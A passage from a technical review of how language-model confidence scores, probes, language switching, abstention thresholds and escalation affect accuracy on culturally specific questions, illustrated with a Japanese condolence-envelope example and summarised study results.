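In the two-culture example, the first model answered 200 questions about the underrepresented culture and got 60 right. Suppose the second model repeats 50 of those 60 right answers. If it also repeats 9.6% of the 140 wrong ones, the two models agree on about 63 answers, of which 79% are right. If it repeats 80% of the wrong ones, they agree on 162 answers, of which 31% are right, barely above the first model's own accuracy of 30%. Anyone who took that agreement as confirmation would be worse off than before.

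The second model therefore needs different knowledge, and a larger model with the same gap may not help much. On *MSQA*, Doubao did better than GPT-5.5 in Chinese and worse in Japanese, so the best checker could depend on the language. For the envelope example, a model trained on a lot of Japanese text would be a sensible checker, though a developer who has such a model may find it simpler to use its answer directly.

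A predictor trained on past results can work whether or not the models disagree. If eight models all fail on questions about Murut funerals in Borneo, the predictor can learn from their graded answers to give low confidence to any model's answer on the subject. But Xiao and colleagues found that their predictor transferred less well to new sets of questions than to new models. It needed graded answers from 5% of a new set to match the calibration of a predictor trained on that set. For sets as large as theirs, that is about 700 answers, which would be much easier to collect for Japanese etiquette than for Murut funerals.

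## Experiments on whether the right answer is stored but not given

A shopper who finds out that an answer is wrong still doesn't know which knot to use. If the model has stored the right answer, though, a system might find it by sampling many answers to the same question, scoring its confidence in each, and returning the one with the highest score. Suppose nine of ten samples recommend the *chō-musubi* and one recommends the *musubi-kiri*, but a probe scores the first knot at 10% and the second at 45%. The system would then return the *musubi-kiri*, which is correct. This is the best argument that confidence methods can correct knowledge errors, since nobody has to add any knowledge about envelopes to the model.

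To pick out the right answer, the score only has to rank it above the wrong answers to the same question, so it doesn't need to be calibrated. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this ranking, because AUROC usually compares answers to different questions. A score that gives 90% to every answer on easy questions and 10% to every answer on hard ones can have a high AUROC, but it can't be used to choose between two answers to the same question.

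### Stored and expressed knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by this kind of ranking. Let $A$ be the right answers to a question $q$, including different wordings, and $W$ the plausible wrong ones. If a scoring method gives an answer $a$ the score $S(q,a)$, then

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\bigr]$$

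For a given question, $K$ is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Expressed knowledge is the average $K$ for the best score that uses only the model's token probabilities. P(True) is one such score. Stored knowledge is the average $K$ for a linear probe that reads the model's activations when it processes the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if its stored knowledge is significantly higher than its expressed knowledge.

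One of the questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B's six candidate answers included two right ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Score | Pairs in the right order | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 | BMW |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | BMW |
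| P(True) | 5 of 8 | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) |
| Probe | 8 of 8 | Volvo Buses |

The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at only 0.465, so a rule that withheld every answer below 50% would have thrown away the right one.

The full experiment used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers collected the model's default answer and 1,000 random samples, and had another language model grade them. In 64% of cases the reference answer was not among the samples, so they added it by hand. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

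The probe's average $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best token-probability score. The gap depended heavily on the model, at 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. A 40% higher $K$ doesn't mean that a system could answer 40% more questions correctly, because $K$ measures ranking across all the candidate answers, while a user sees only the top one.

### Choosing among a thousand answers

Gekhman and colleagues also measured accuracy when the system returns the top-scoring answer. These are averages over the three models:

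| Answer returned | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3 |
| The model's default answer | 21.2 |
| Most common answer | 22.0 |
| Highest token probability | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with missing right answers added | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the model's own answers | 44.3 |

Choosing answers by probe score raised accuracy by 2.5 points over the default answer. So a confidence score can correct some factual errors without new information about those facts, but the gain is small for a method that used 1,000 samples per question.

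Accuracy here is the share of questions whose candidates include a right answer, multiplied by the share of those questions for which the score ranks a right answer first. The candidates included a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, and the probe picked one in 53% of those cases. A better score could therefore raise accuracy by at most 20.6 percentage points. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, so even a much better score might not rank them all first.

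For the other 56% of questions, all the model's answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer to the candidates for these questions, and the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so these right answers were extremely unlikely to come up in normal use.

The right examples in the probe's training were all default answers, but if it had only learned to recognize the model's favourite answers, it would have given a low rank to an answer the model never generated. It is harder to rule out that the probe scores real names higher, because the added answers came from a database, while some of the model's 1,000 samples may have been invented names.

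Even if the model knows the right answer, the system can't use that knowledge unless someone adds the answer to the list of candidates. For almost half of the questions, the model didn't produce the right answer, and the probe didn't pick it even when the researchers added it. The model may never have learned those facts.

### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

Larger models seem to have stored more than they can recall, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded nearly all the facts in their test, also compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

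| | Least-viewed pages (%) | Most-viewed pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5 | 99.5 |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3 | 84.6 |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4 | 95.9 |

Without reasoning, the model recalled about 60% of all rare facts. That share would have been only 63% if the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, but 80% if it had recalled the rare facts it did encode as readily as popular ones. For this model and this source, the problem with rare facts is therefore mostly recall.

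Step-by-step reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. These are corrections because the models replaced wrong answers with right ones. They didn't depend on a confidence score, since the models reasoned about every question.

Small models are more likely to lack a fact altogether. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. A Murut funeral custom may also be much more obscure than anything in the least-viewed fifth of this sample, because it may have no Wikipedia page.

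### Facts that a model gives in only one language

The language of a question can also determine whether a model recalls a fact. On *MSQA*, translating questions into English raised the score by 4.4 points, but newer tests suggest that translating is the wrong choice for strong models.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, most of them from local exams. GPT-5.5 translated each question into English and sorted the questions by type. Some concern local knowledge, such as folk practices and local historical figures, that appears mainly in sources from the region. Others, such as mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. The table shows accuracy in percent:

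| Model | Local knowledge, original language | Local knowledge, English | Universal knowledge, original language | Universal knowledge, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.2 | 63.3 | 81.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5 | 63.4 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 60.8 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.0 | 51.0 | 70.9 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.3 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.8 | 42.0 | 60.1 | 69.7 |
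| Mistral 7B | 32.4 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 53.6 |

The strongest models lost 6 to 12 points on local knowledge when the question was in English. The weakest two gained, probably because they understand English much better than the original languages. But in every row, switching to English helped less or hurt more on local questions than on universal ones, by 5 to 11 points. So some local facts seem easier to recall in the local language, though an English translation may also lose a clue in the original term. Romanou and colleagues also found facts, concentrated in particular countries, that models missed in both languages, so switching language can't recover them.

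Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, reached a similar conclusion with about 80 models and 13 languages. They estimated each model's ability $\theta$ on a log-odds scale and subtracted the general effect of language from the effect on cultural questions:

$$\bigl(\theta^{\text{cultural}}_{\text{local}} - \theta^{\text{cultural}}_{\text{English}}\bigr) - \bigl(\theta^{\text{general}}_{\text{local}} - \theta^{\text{general}}_{\text{English}}\bigr)$$

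The result was positive, favouring the local language, in 98% of model-language combinations. But the local language isn't always the better choice in practice. For Telugu and Nepali, the first bracket averaged −0.27, so a cultural question with a 50% chance of being answered correctly in English would have only a 43% chance in the local language. For Chinese it averaged +0.48, which would raise the chance from 50% to 62%.

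The design probably exaggerates the local advantage. The general questions were translated from an English test and the cultural ones from tests in the local language, so anything lost in translation would lower scores on general questions in the local language and on cultural questions in English. Both effects would increase the measured advantage. The exam questions that Romanou and colleagues used all came from local sources, so translation affects both types in the same direction.

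A system can use these differences by matching the language to the question. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, had a model identify which of five language communities a question belonged to and then answer in that language. On 857 questions about local society, culture and geography, accuracy rose from 77.7% with the best single language to 79.5%, or about 15 more right answers, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 12.2 points to 10.3. This correction came from identifying the culture, not from any confidence score. GPT-4 wrote the questions, so they may cover well-known facts and leave less room for improvement than questions about obscure customs would.

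Naming the country in the prompt may be as effective as switching to the local language. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave more locally appropriate answers to English prompts that stated the cultural context than to local-language prompts that didn't. The explicit prompts also made the answers more uniform and more stereotyped, which is a drawback when local people disagree about the answer.

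*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) suggests that repeated sampling could also help. It found that a model's guesses in another language were more spread out but centred on the answer the model gave in the original language. If a model knows in Hindi that an organization dates from 1992 but can't retrieve this in another language, averaging its guesses in that language could therefore recover the date. Knots can't be averaged, so sampling would help with the envelope only if the *musubi-kiri* was the most common answer.

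### Letting confidence choose the language

Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, let confidence make the choice. The system first asks a multiple-choice question in its own language. It repeats the question with an English translation alongside if confidence is low, or if the model's better-calibrated middle layers confidently favour a different option. The table shows results for the two languages with the least training text, Urdu and Yoruba, with ECE in brackets:

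| Test | Model | Question's own language | Best fixed setting | Switching by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% (12.4) | 44.6% (12.4) | 55.2% (7.7) |
| Reading comprehension | Qwen3 4B | 46.0% (9.4) | 85.4% (6.5) | 71.1% (13.2) |
| Exam questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% (10.0) | 33.7% (13.5) | 28.6% (4.0) |
| Exam questions | Qwen3 4B | 28.6% (12.8) | 44.6% (17.6) | 38.0% (10.7) |

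Switching based on confidence was more accurate than using the question's own language in all 12 comparisons, which covered two tests, two models and three groups of languages. But it beat the best fixed setting in only three, all with Llama on reading comprehension. In the other nine, always using English or always using both languages would have been more accurate. A developer would need some graded answers to find the best fixed setting, but the switching method also needs them to set its thresholds.

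The paper's largest reported gain, 37.7 points for Qwen, comes from a second method that adds reasoning in both languages. This method reached 83.6% on reading comprehension in Urdu and Yoruba, 1.8 points less than translating everything into English.

Llama's result in the first row is the best evidence for selection by confidence, because neither the original-language prompt nor the bilingual prompt exceeded 45% on its own. It isn't evidence of facts the model stores but fails to give, because the reading test supplies the passage that contains the answer. Some of the gain may also come from replacing responses that weren't answers, since the single-language prompts in the paper's one Yoruba example produced blank or invalid output.

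### Prompts that contain the right answer

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) reports much larger gains from adding distractors, or plausible wrong answers, which raised accuracy by up to 460% and cut ECE by up to 90%. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

However, the model writes its own answer in the baseline, while the prompt with distractors gives it four options that include the right answer, so guessing at random would get 25%. The 460% figure matches GPT-4o-mini's rise from 8.5% to 47.4% on a set of hard factual questions. By the same measure, Llama 3 8B improved by about 820%, from 4.8% to 44.0%, so the relative gains mostly reflect how low the baseline was.

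GPT-4o-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 75 points to 32 because the task became easier. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell only from about 83% to 79%.

Guessing doesn't explain the whole gain in accuracy. If GPT-4o-mini guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, its 47.4% would mean it recognized 30% of the answers, far more than the 8.5% it could produce. Some of that difference may be latent knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern for questions that reverse the order in which the source text mentions two things. Models were worse at answering these in their own words, but not at picking the answer from a list. However, a model can do well by eliminating options that look wrong, and GPT-4o-mini had written the distractors itself.

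This could still be useful where a list of possible answers already exists. For example, an online store has a catalogue of every envelope it sells, so its assistant could choose from the catalogue without anyone marking the right answer. A question about the number of gong strokes at a Murut funeral has no such list.

### Training on the model's own confidence

Another apparent exception comes from reinforcement learning methods that train reasoning models without an answer key, by rewarding a model for its own confidence. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes one such method, Intuitor, which rewards responses whose token probabilities concentrate on a few options. Other methods sample several answers, treat the most common one as correct and reward the responses that agree with it. Accuracy can rise under these methods, so confidence alone can seem to have produced knowledge.

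For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, 60% of its samples are right. On the other 40, 30% are right and 70% give the same wrong answer. A random sample is right 48% of the time. If training then rewards the most common answer to each question until the model always gives it, accuracy rises to 60% overall but falls from 30% to zero on the 40 harder questions. The remaining errors are now self-consistent, so they can no longer be detected by semantic entropy. Always returning the most common answer would have scored 60% without the training.

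On the factual questions in *Inside-Out*, the most common answer was right 22.0% of the time, the default answer 21.2%, and a randomly sampled answer 13.3%. Training that only made the most common answers more common could therefore show a large gain over random sampling but improve on the default answer by less than a percentage point.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether wrong majority answers harm a model when it trains with them. It compared training with the true answers, with the model's own majority answers, and with only the majority answers that were correct. With all the majority answers, performance improved at first and then fell sharply. Before the fall, the majority answers had been getting steadily less accurate, so the model was learning from its own errors and then producing more of them. Leaving out the wrong answers kept performance stable, but this isn't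 a practical alternative because identifying them requires the true answers.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that all methods of this kind amplify preferences the model already has. They help while the model's confidence matches correctness, but eventually fail whatever the training settings. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) disputes that failure is inevitable, reporting that models that start out confident never collapse, even in much longer training. But in the envelope example, a model that starts out confident in the *chō-musubi* would be rewarded each time it recommended it, and could remain stable while still being wrong.

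### Adding cultural text and training

None of these methods can supply a fact that the model has never learned. For comparison, *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model directly on cultural material, which makes its internal representations of texts from one culture more alike and separates them from those of other cultures. The model also checks whether its output fits the intended culture and revises it if not. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on several cross-cultural benchmarks.

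That gain doesn't show that the model lacked facts or that the training supplied them. The method targets idioms, forms of address and tone rather than factual knowledge. The paper opens with an assistant that recommends beef to a user from Varanasi, a Hindu holy city in India. Most language models have probably learned that many Hindus avoid beef, so the training may mainly help them apply that knowledge.

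*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) better isolates the role of missing text. The researchers took a model trained on English text that mentioned the people and things in the test questions, then continued its training on Persian text with every mention of them removed. When they asked about these subjects in Persian, with wrong options chosen to defeat easy guesses, they found very little sign that the model could use what it had learned in English.

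Models trained on more local text seem to have better access to local facts in that language. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a test of everyday knowledge, found that models built specifically for French, German or Italian often did at least as well in that language as in English. This comparison is less controlled, because the models differ in more than their data. If the Persian result also holds for customs and in the other direction, adding Japanese pages about the *musubi-kiri* could correct the assistant's advice in Japanese but not in English.

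## Experiments on abstaining, searching and warning users

An assistant that has never learned about the *musubi-kiri* can still keep a shopper from buying the wrong envelope by withholding its answer, consulting another source or warning her that it may be wrong. To choose among these actions based on its confidence score, it needs a rule for which action to take at each score.

### When it pays to abstain

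Kalai and colleagues propose such a rule for tests of language models. Each question states a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p > t$, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. (The 2025 preprint lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

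Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining, so a model can raise its expected score by guessing even when its confidence is close to zero. The researchers want existing benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if the others kept rewarding guesses.

The rule works only if the confidence is accurate for the specific question. An assistant that is 95% confident in the *chō-musubi* would recommend it even at $t = 0.9$, where a wrong answer loses 9 points. Confidence that is accurate only on average isn't enough. In the two-culture example, pooled recalibration gives every answer 78% confidence, so at $t = 0.75$ the system answers everything and scores $780 - 3 \times 220 = 120$ points. With separate recalibration, it withholds the 200 answers about the underrepresented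 culture and scores $720 - 3 \times 80 = 480$.

### A model that abstains and a model that guesses

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that counts unanswered questions separately from wrong answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* noted that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, left more questions unanswered than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o did, perhaps because reasoning helped them recognize what they didn't know. Kalai and colleagues later used the test to compare a model that often abstains with one that nearly always guesses. The last two columns apply the penalty rule to their figures, in points per 100 questions:

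| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earns one point, deducting more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. With a deduction of a full point, even gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored higher by never answering, because it got only 46% of its attempted questions right.

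Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give newer figures for four leading models. They also tried a simple way to make the models abstain. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The paper reports scores with and without a 1-point penalty. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, so the shares below may be off by a point:

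| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Right, with check (%) | Wrong, with check (%) | Abstained, with check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but only a third from Claude Opus 4.5. That model already abstained on a third of the questions, so its errors may have been more likely to repeat. For every model, most of the remaining errors were answers it gave twice.

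The check also lowered each model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, which would discourage a developer who competes on accuracy. Stating the penalty in the prompt changes that incentive. At a penalty of 1, stating it raised all four models' scores even without the check, by 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 20 for Grok 4. The check then raised every model's score further. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they were still answering many questions they should have skipped.

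### Whether models obey a stated threshold

These four models at least abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Moon found that smaller open models followed such thresholds much less closely. The main test used 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters and questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a dataset whose subjects range from famous to obscure.

At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 points. Without it, the same change lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should raise it. Some checkpoints also declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, in the worst case on 40% of the questions.

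A model may abstain often only because the prompt offered abstention as a reply. Larger models of up to 32 billion parameters did little better, and their abstention rates rose by at most 4.8 points between the two thresholds.

A developer can take the decision away from the model. Moon's software asked each model whether its own answer was true, recalibrated the resulting probability with isotonic regression, and returned the answer only if the new confidence exceeded the threshold. The table shows averages over the 12 checkpoints:

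| Threshold | Model decides: answered (%) | Model decides: right when answering (%) | Software decides: answered (%) | Software decides: right when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 82 | 46 | 71 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 84 | 17 | 82 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 81 | 4 | 89 |

When the model decided whether to answer, it did so about equally often at every threshold, but when the software decided, the model answered less often as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.5, using the software scored clearly higher, mainly because the model then answered more of the questions worth attempting. The two methods scored almost the same at the two higher thresholds.

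The software's calibrator had learned from graded answers to the same kind of questions. When Moon fitted it to TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had never answered. Fitting the calibrator to PopQA and applying it to TriviaQA was safer, because the system then answered too few questions rather than too many.

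### One threshold in 51 languages

A confidence threshold that keeps errors rare can still leave some users without answers. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on 1,000 requests to a digital assistant, each in 51 languages. The model picked what the user wanted from 59 options, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The software acted on the top option if the model gave it a probability of at least 90%, and otherwise passed the request to a person.

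One of the requests was "hey siri what's the time". OpenAI's model, gpt-6-luna, chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 98%, 52% and 30%. Only the English speaker would have got an immediate answer. The table compares English with Swahili over all the requests, including Swahili requests that another model had first translated into English:

| Model | Input | Coverage (%) | Errors among handled requests (%) | Right answers passed to a person (% of all requests) |
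|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | English | 59 | 5.1 | 22 |
| | Swahili | 36 | 5.8 | 32 |
| | Swahili, translated | 58 | 7.1 | – |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | English | 75 | 3.6 | 16 |
| | Swahili | 41 | 5.2 | 33 |
| | Swahili, translated | 72 | 4.8 | – |
| Perplexity Decider | English | 78 | 3.6 | 13 |
| | Swahili | 48 | 4.0 | 24 |
| | Swahili, translated | 76 | 6.1 | – |

With every model, the software handled a larger share of requests itself in English than in any of the other 50 languages. The error rate on the requests it handled was no higher than 8.2% in any language. People who used other languages mainly lost speed and convenience, because the software sent many of their requests to a person even though it had understood them correctly.

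Some of this gap is appropriate, because the models were less accurate in most other languages and a calibrated model should be less confident where it is less often right. But when Yao and colleagues looked only at requests that a model got right in both English and the other language, the English version still cleared the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 points more often on average. A developer who monitored only ECE could miss this difference. For gpt-6-luna, every language's ECE was within 1.8 points of the English figure, even though coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English.

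Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, aiming for 5% errors in every language, but coverage in English was still 17.3 to 18.9 points above the average of the others. A threshold only selects a point on the trade-off between errors and coverage, and that trade-off was worse outside English.

Separate thresholds also need graded examples from each language. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe how to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among returned answers below a limit. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the $n$ graded answers that pass it, takes the share $\hat{R}$ of them that are wrong, and adds a safety margin. One version of the resulting upper bound is

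$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is higher than the bound. The developer then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound stays below the limit. If 200 answers pass and 6 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, but the bound at $\gamma = 5\%$ is 11.7%. An exact binomial calculation gives about 6%.

Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by luck, so the proof divides the allowed risk by the number of candidates. The printed algorithm omits this division, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm as written. Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 thresholds, with a 5% limit on errors and a 10% allowed risk of exceeding that limit. Even a threshold that let through no errors would need 122 accepted answers to pass, because $0.95^{122}$ is just below $0.1/50$, but the experiment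 had only 83 graded requests per language. With 300 per language, a more efficient test found an acceptable threshold in 63% of trials for Microsoft's model and 55% for Perplexity's. For gpt-6-luna, it found one in only 18% of trials, even with 500 requests per language.

Translating the requests into English helped more, cutting the gap from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 on requests that a model got right in both languages. At the common 5% error target, English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points. The original test set consisted of English requests and their translations, so translating back might have restored the original English. But the gap also appeared when native speakers of 16 African languages had written the requests. The models handled human English translations of these requests more often than the originals, by 25.0 to 33.4 points.

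Strong models tend to answer questions about local knowledge, such as one about the condolence envelope, less accurately in English. Translating such a question into English could therefore raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer above the threshold. Translation loses little when the question is what time it is, since that means the same in any language.

### When abstaining makes the remaining answers worse

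In the Swahili example, the threshold withheld too many right answers. A threshold can also let wrong answers through while most of the answers it withholds are right. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* with image and text classifiers on five data sets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more, but accuracy rose less, or fell, for the groups that started with the lowest accuracy.

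On one test of sentence pairs, withholding half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, which widened the gap from 12 points to 20. On a test of hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier became more selective. This can happen when, for example, a classifier learns to detect fluid around the lungs by looking for a chest tube in the X-ray, because doctors often treat the fluid with one. It can then miss the fluid in patients who have no tube yet, who most need the diagnosis.

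Jones and colleagues analyse this with a quantity called the margin, which is the confidence in an answer if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ keeps answers whose margin $M$ is at least $\tau$ or at most $-\tau$, so accuracy among the answers it keeps is

$$\frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}$$

Suppose a group's margins follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred on 0.5, the model gets 69% of the answers right, and abstaining below a confidence threshold of 1 raises accuracy on the questions it still answers to 82%. If the curve is centred on −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a family of symmetric curves, accuracy before any abstention determines whether abstaining raises or lowers it.

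Real margins need not follow such a curve, and on most of the five data sets the worst group's accuracy moved up and down. But errors about customs could well follow one. A model that substitutes a familiar custom may be very confident when it is wrong, and less confident where it has only partly learned the local custom. Raising the threshold would then remove the local answers first.

Jones and colleagues got better results by training classifiers to be about equally accurate on every group. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group, but this training requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. The equivalent for a language model would be to improve its answers about the neglected culture before relying on abstention.

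*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) presents a method for improving a model's decision to abstain. The model proposes an answer, comments on it in three languages related to the language of the question, and then decides whether to abstain. Feedback in related languages may expose gaps that feedback in a single language would miss. For example, a model might detect a mistake about Borneo more easily when it writes in Indonesian than in English. The method is unlikely to help much if the model learned the same false claim about a custom in all of these languages, or if the custom appears in none of them.

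### Searching the web or asking a larger model

A system that doubts its answer can look for a better one instead of abstaining. The usual procedure is:

1. The model answers the question.
2. Software computes a confidence score for the answer, for example from the token probabilities.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the system returns the answer.
4. If not, the system searches the web and has the model answer again with the results in its prompt, or it passes the question to a larger model and returns that model's answer.

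A wrong answer with high confidence leaves this procedure at the third step. If the threshold is 70% and the assistant is 95% confident in the *chō-musubi*, it recommends that knot without searching, even if the first search result would have shown the right one. This puts a ceiling on the accuracy of the whole system:

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - P(\text{wrong and above the threshold})$$

Suppose a model is more than 90% confident on 80% of questions and gets 40% of those right, which is within the usual range on *MSQA*. If it searches only when its confidence is 90% or lower, it won't search on the 48% of questions that it answers confidently but wrongly, so even a perfect search engine could not raise its accuracy above 52%.

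Searching on every question avoids the problem but makes no use of confidence, and it helped only a little on *MSQA*. Kalai and colleagues also point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when it finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a made-up answer.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested escalation from a small model to a larger one. They used pairs of models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters in the small model and 3 to 4 billion in the large one, and asked multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Confidence was the gap between the probabilities of the top two options, and the system escalated the questions with the smallest gaps. AUROC here measures how well low confidence picked out the questions that the small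 model got wrong and the large one got right:

| Test | Small model's accuracy (%) | Large model's accuracy (%) | AUROC | Gain over escalating a random half (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a text | 54–75 | 83–86 | 0.61–0.80 | 2.5–5.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 37–49 | 63–74 | 0.57–0.67 | 1.4–4.7 |
| Exam knowledge and reasoning | 15–21 | 24–29 | 0.49–0.54 | No consistent gain |

On reading comprehension, sending a random half of the questions to the large model would add about 13 to 16 points, half the difference between the two models. Choosing the questions by confidence added less than 5 points more, so most of the improvement came from using a better model.

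Confidence was useless for choosing which exam questions to escalate. Of the three tests, the exam questions are the closest to questions about customs, because the other two supply a text that contains what the model needs. Hossen and colleagues attribute the failure to the small models often being highly confident when they were wrong. Escalation could have corrected more errors, since a perfect choice of which half to escalate would have reached 33–36% accuracy, compared with 20–25% when the choice was based on confidence.

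The perfect choice may exaggerate what any real method could achieve, though. These exam questions have up to ten options, and the large models answered at most 29% correctly, so many of their right answers were probably lucky guesses, which no confidence score can predict.

Using confidence to decide which questions to escalate also gave some languages more access to the large model than others. When Hossen and colleagues ranked the questions in all four languages together, the share they escalated differed between languages by as much as 30 percentage points. Escalating the same share in each language removed this difference with little loss of overall accuracy. Under the joint ranking, languages with lower confidence get more help, the reverse of what happened to the Swahili speakers whose requests had to wait for a person. Users lose out when the small model is wrong but confident in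 their language.

### How people respond to confident wording

A system that returns a doubtful answer can still warn the user. Many assistants would do this with a phrase such as "I think it's" rather than a number, so the effect depends on how people interpret the phrase. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied both these phrases and how people respond to them.

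Researchers gave three models 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, with worked examples that prompted the models to express certainty or doubt. Native-level speakers rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on these ratings rated the phrases of the two Llama models. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong phrases, and the Llama models were no more accurate.

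Rathi and colleagues then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. With each question came the opening words of a model's reply, but not the answer itself. The participant chose either to rely on the model or to look the answer up. The table shows the main results, with a last row that multiplies the first row by the third:

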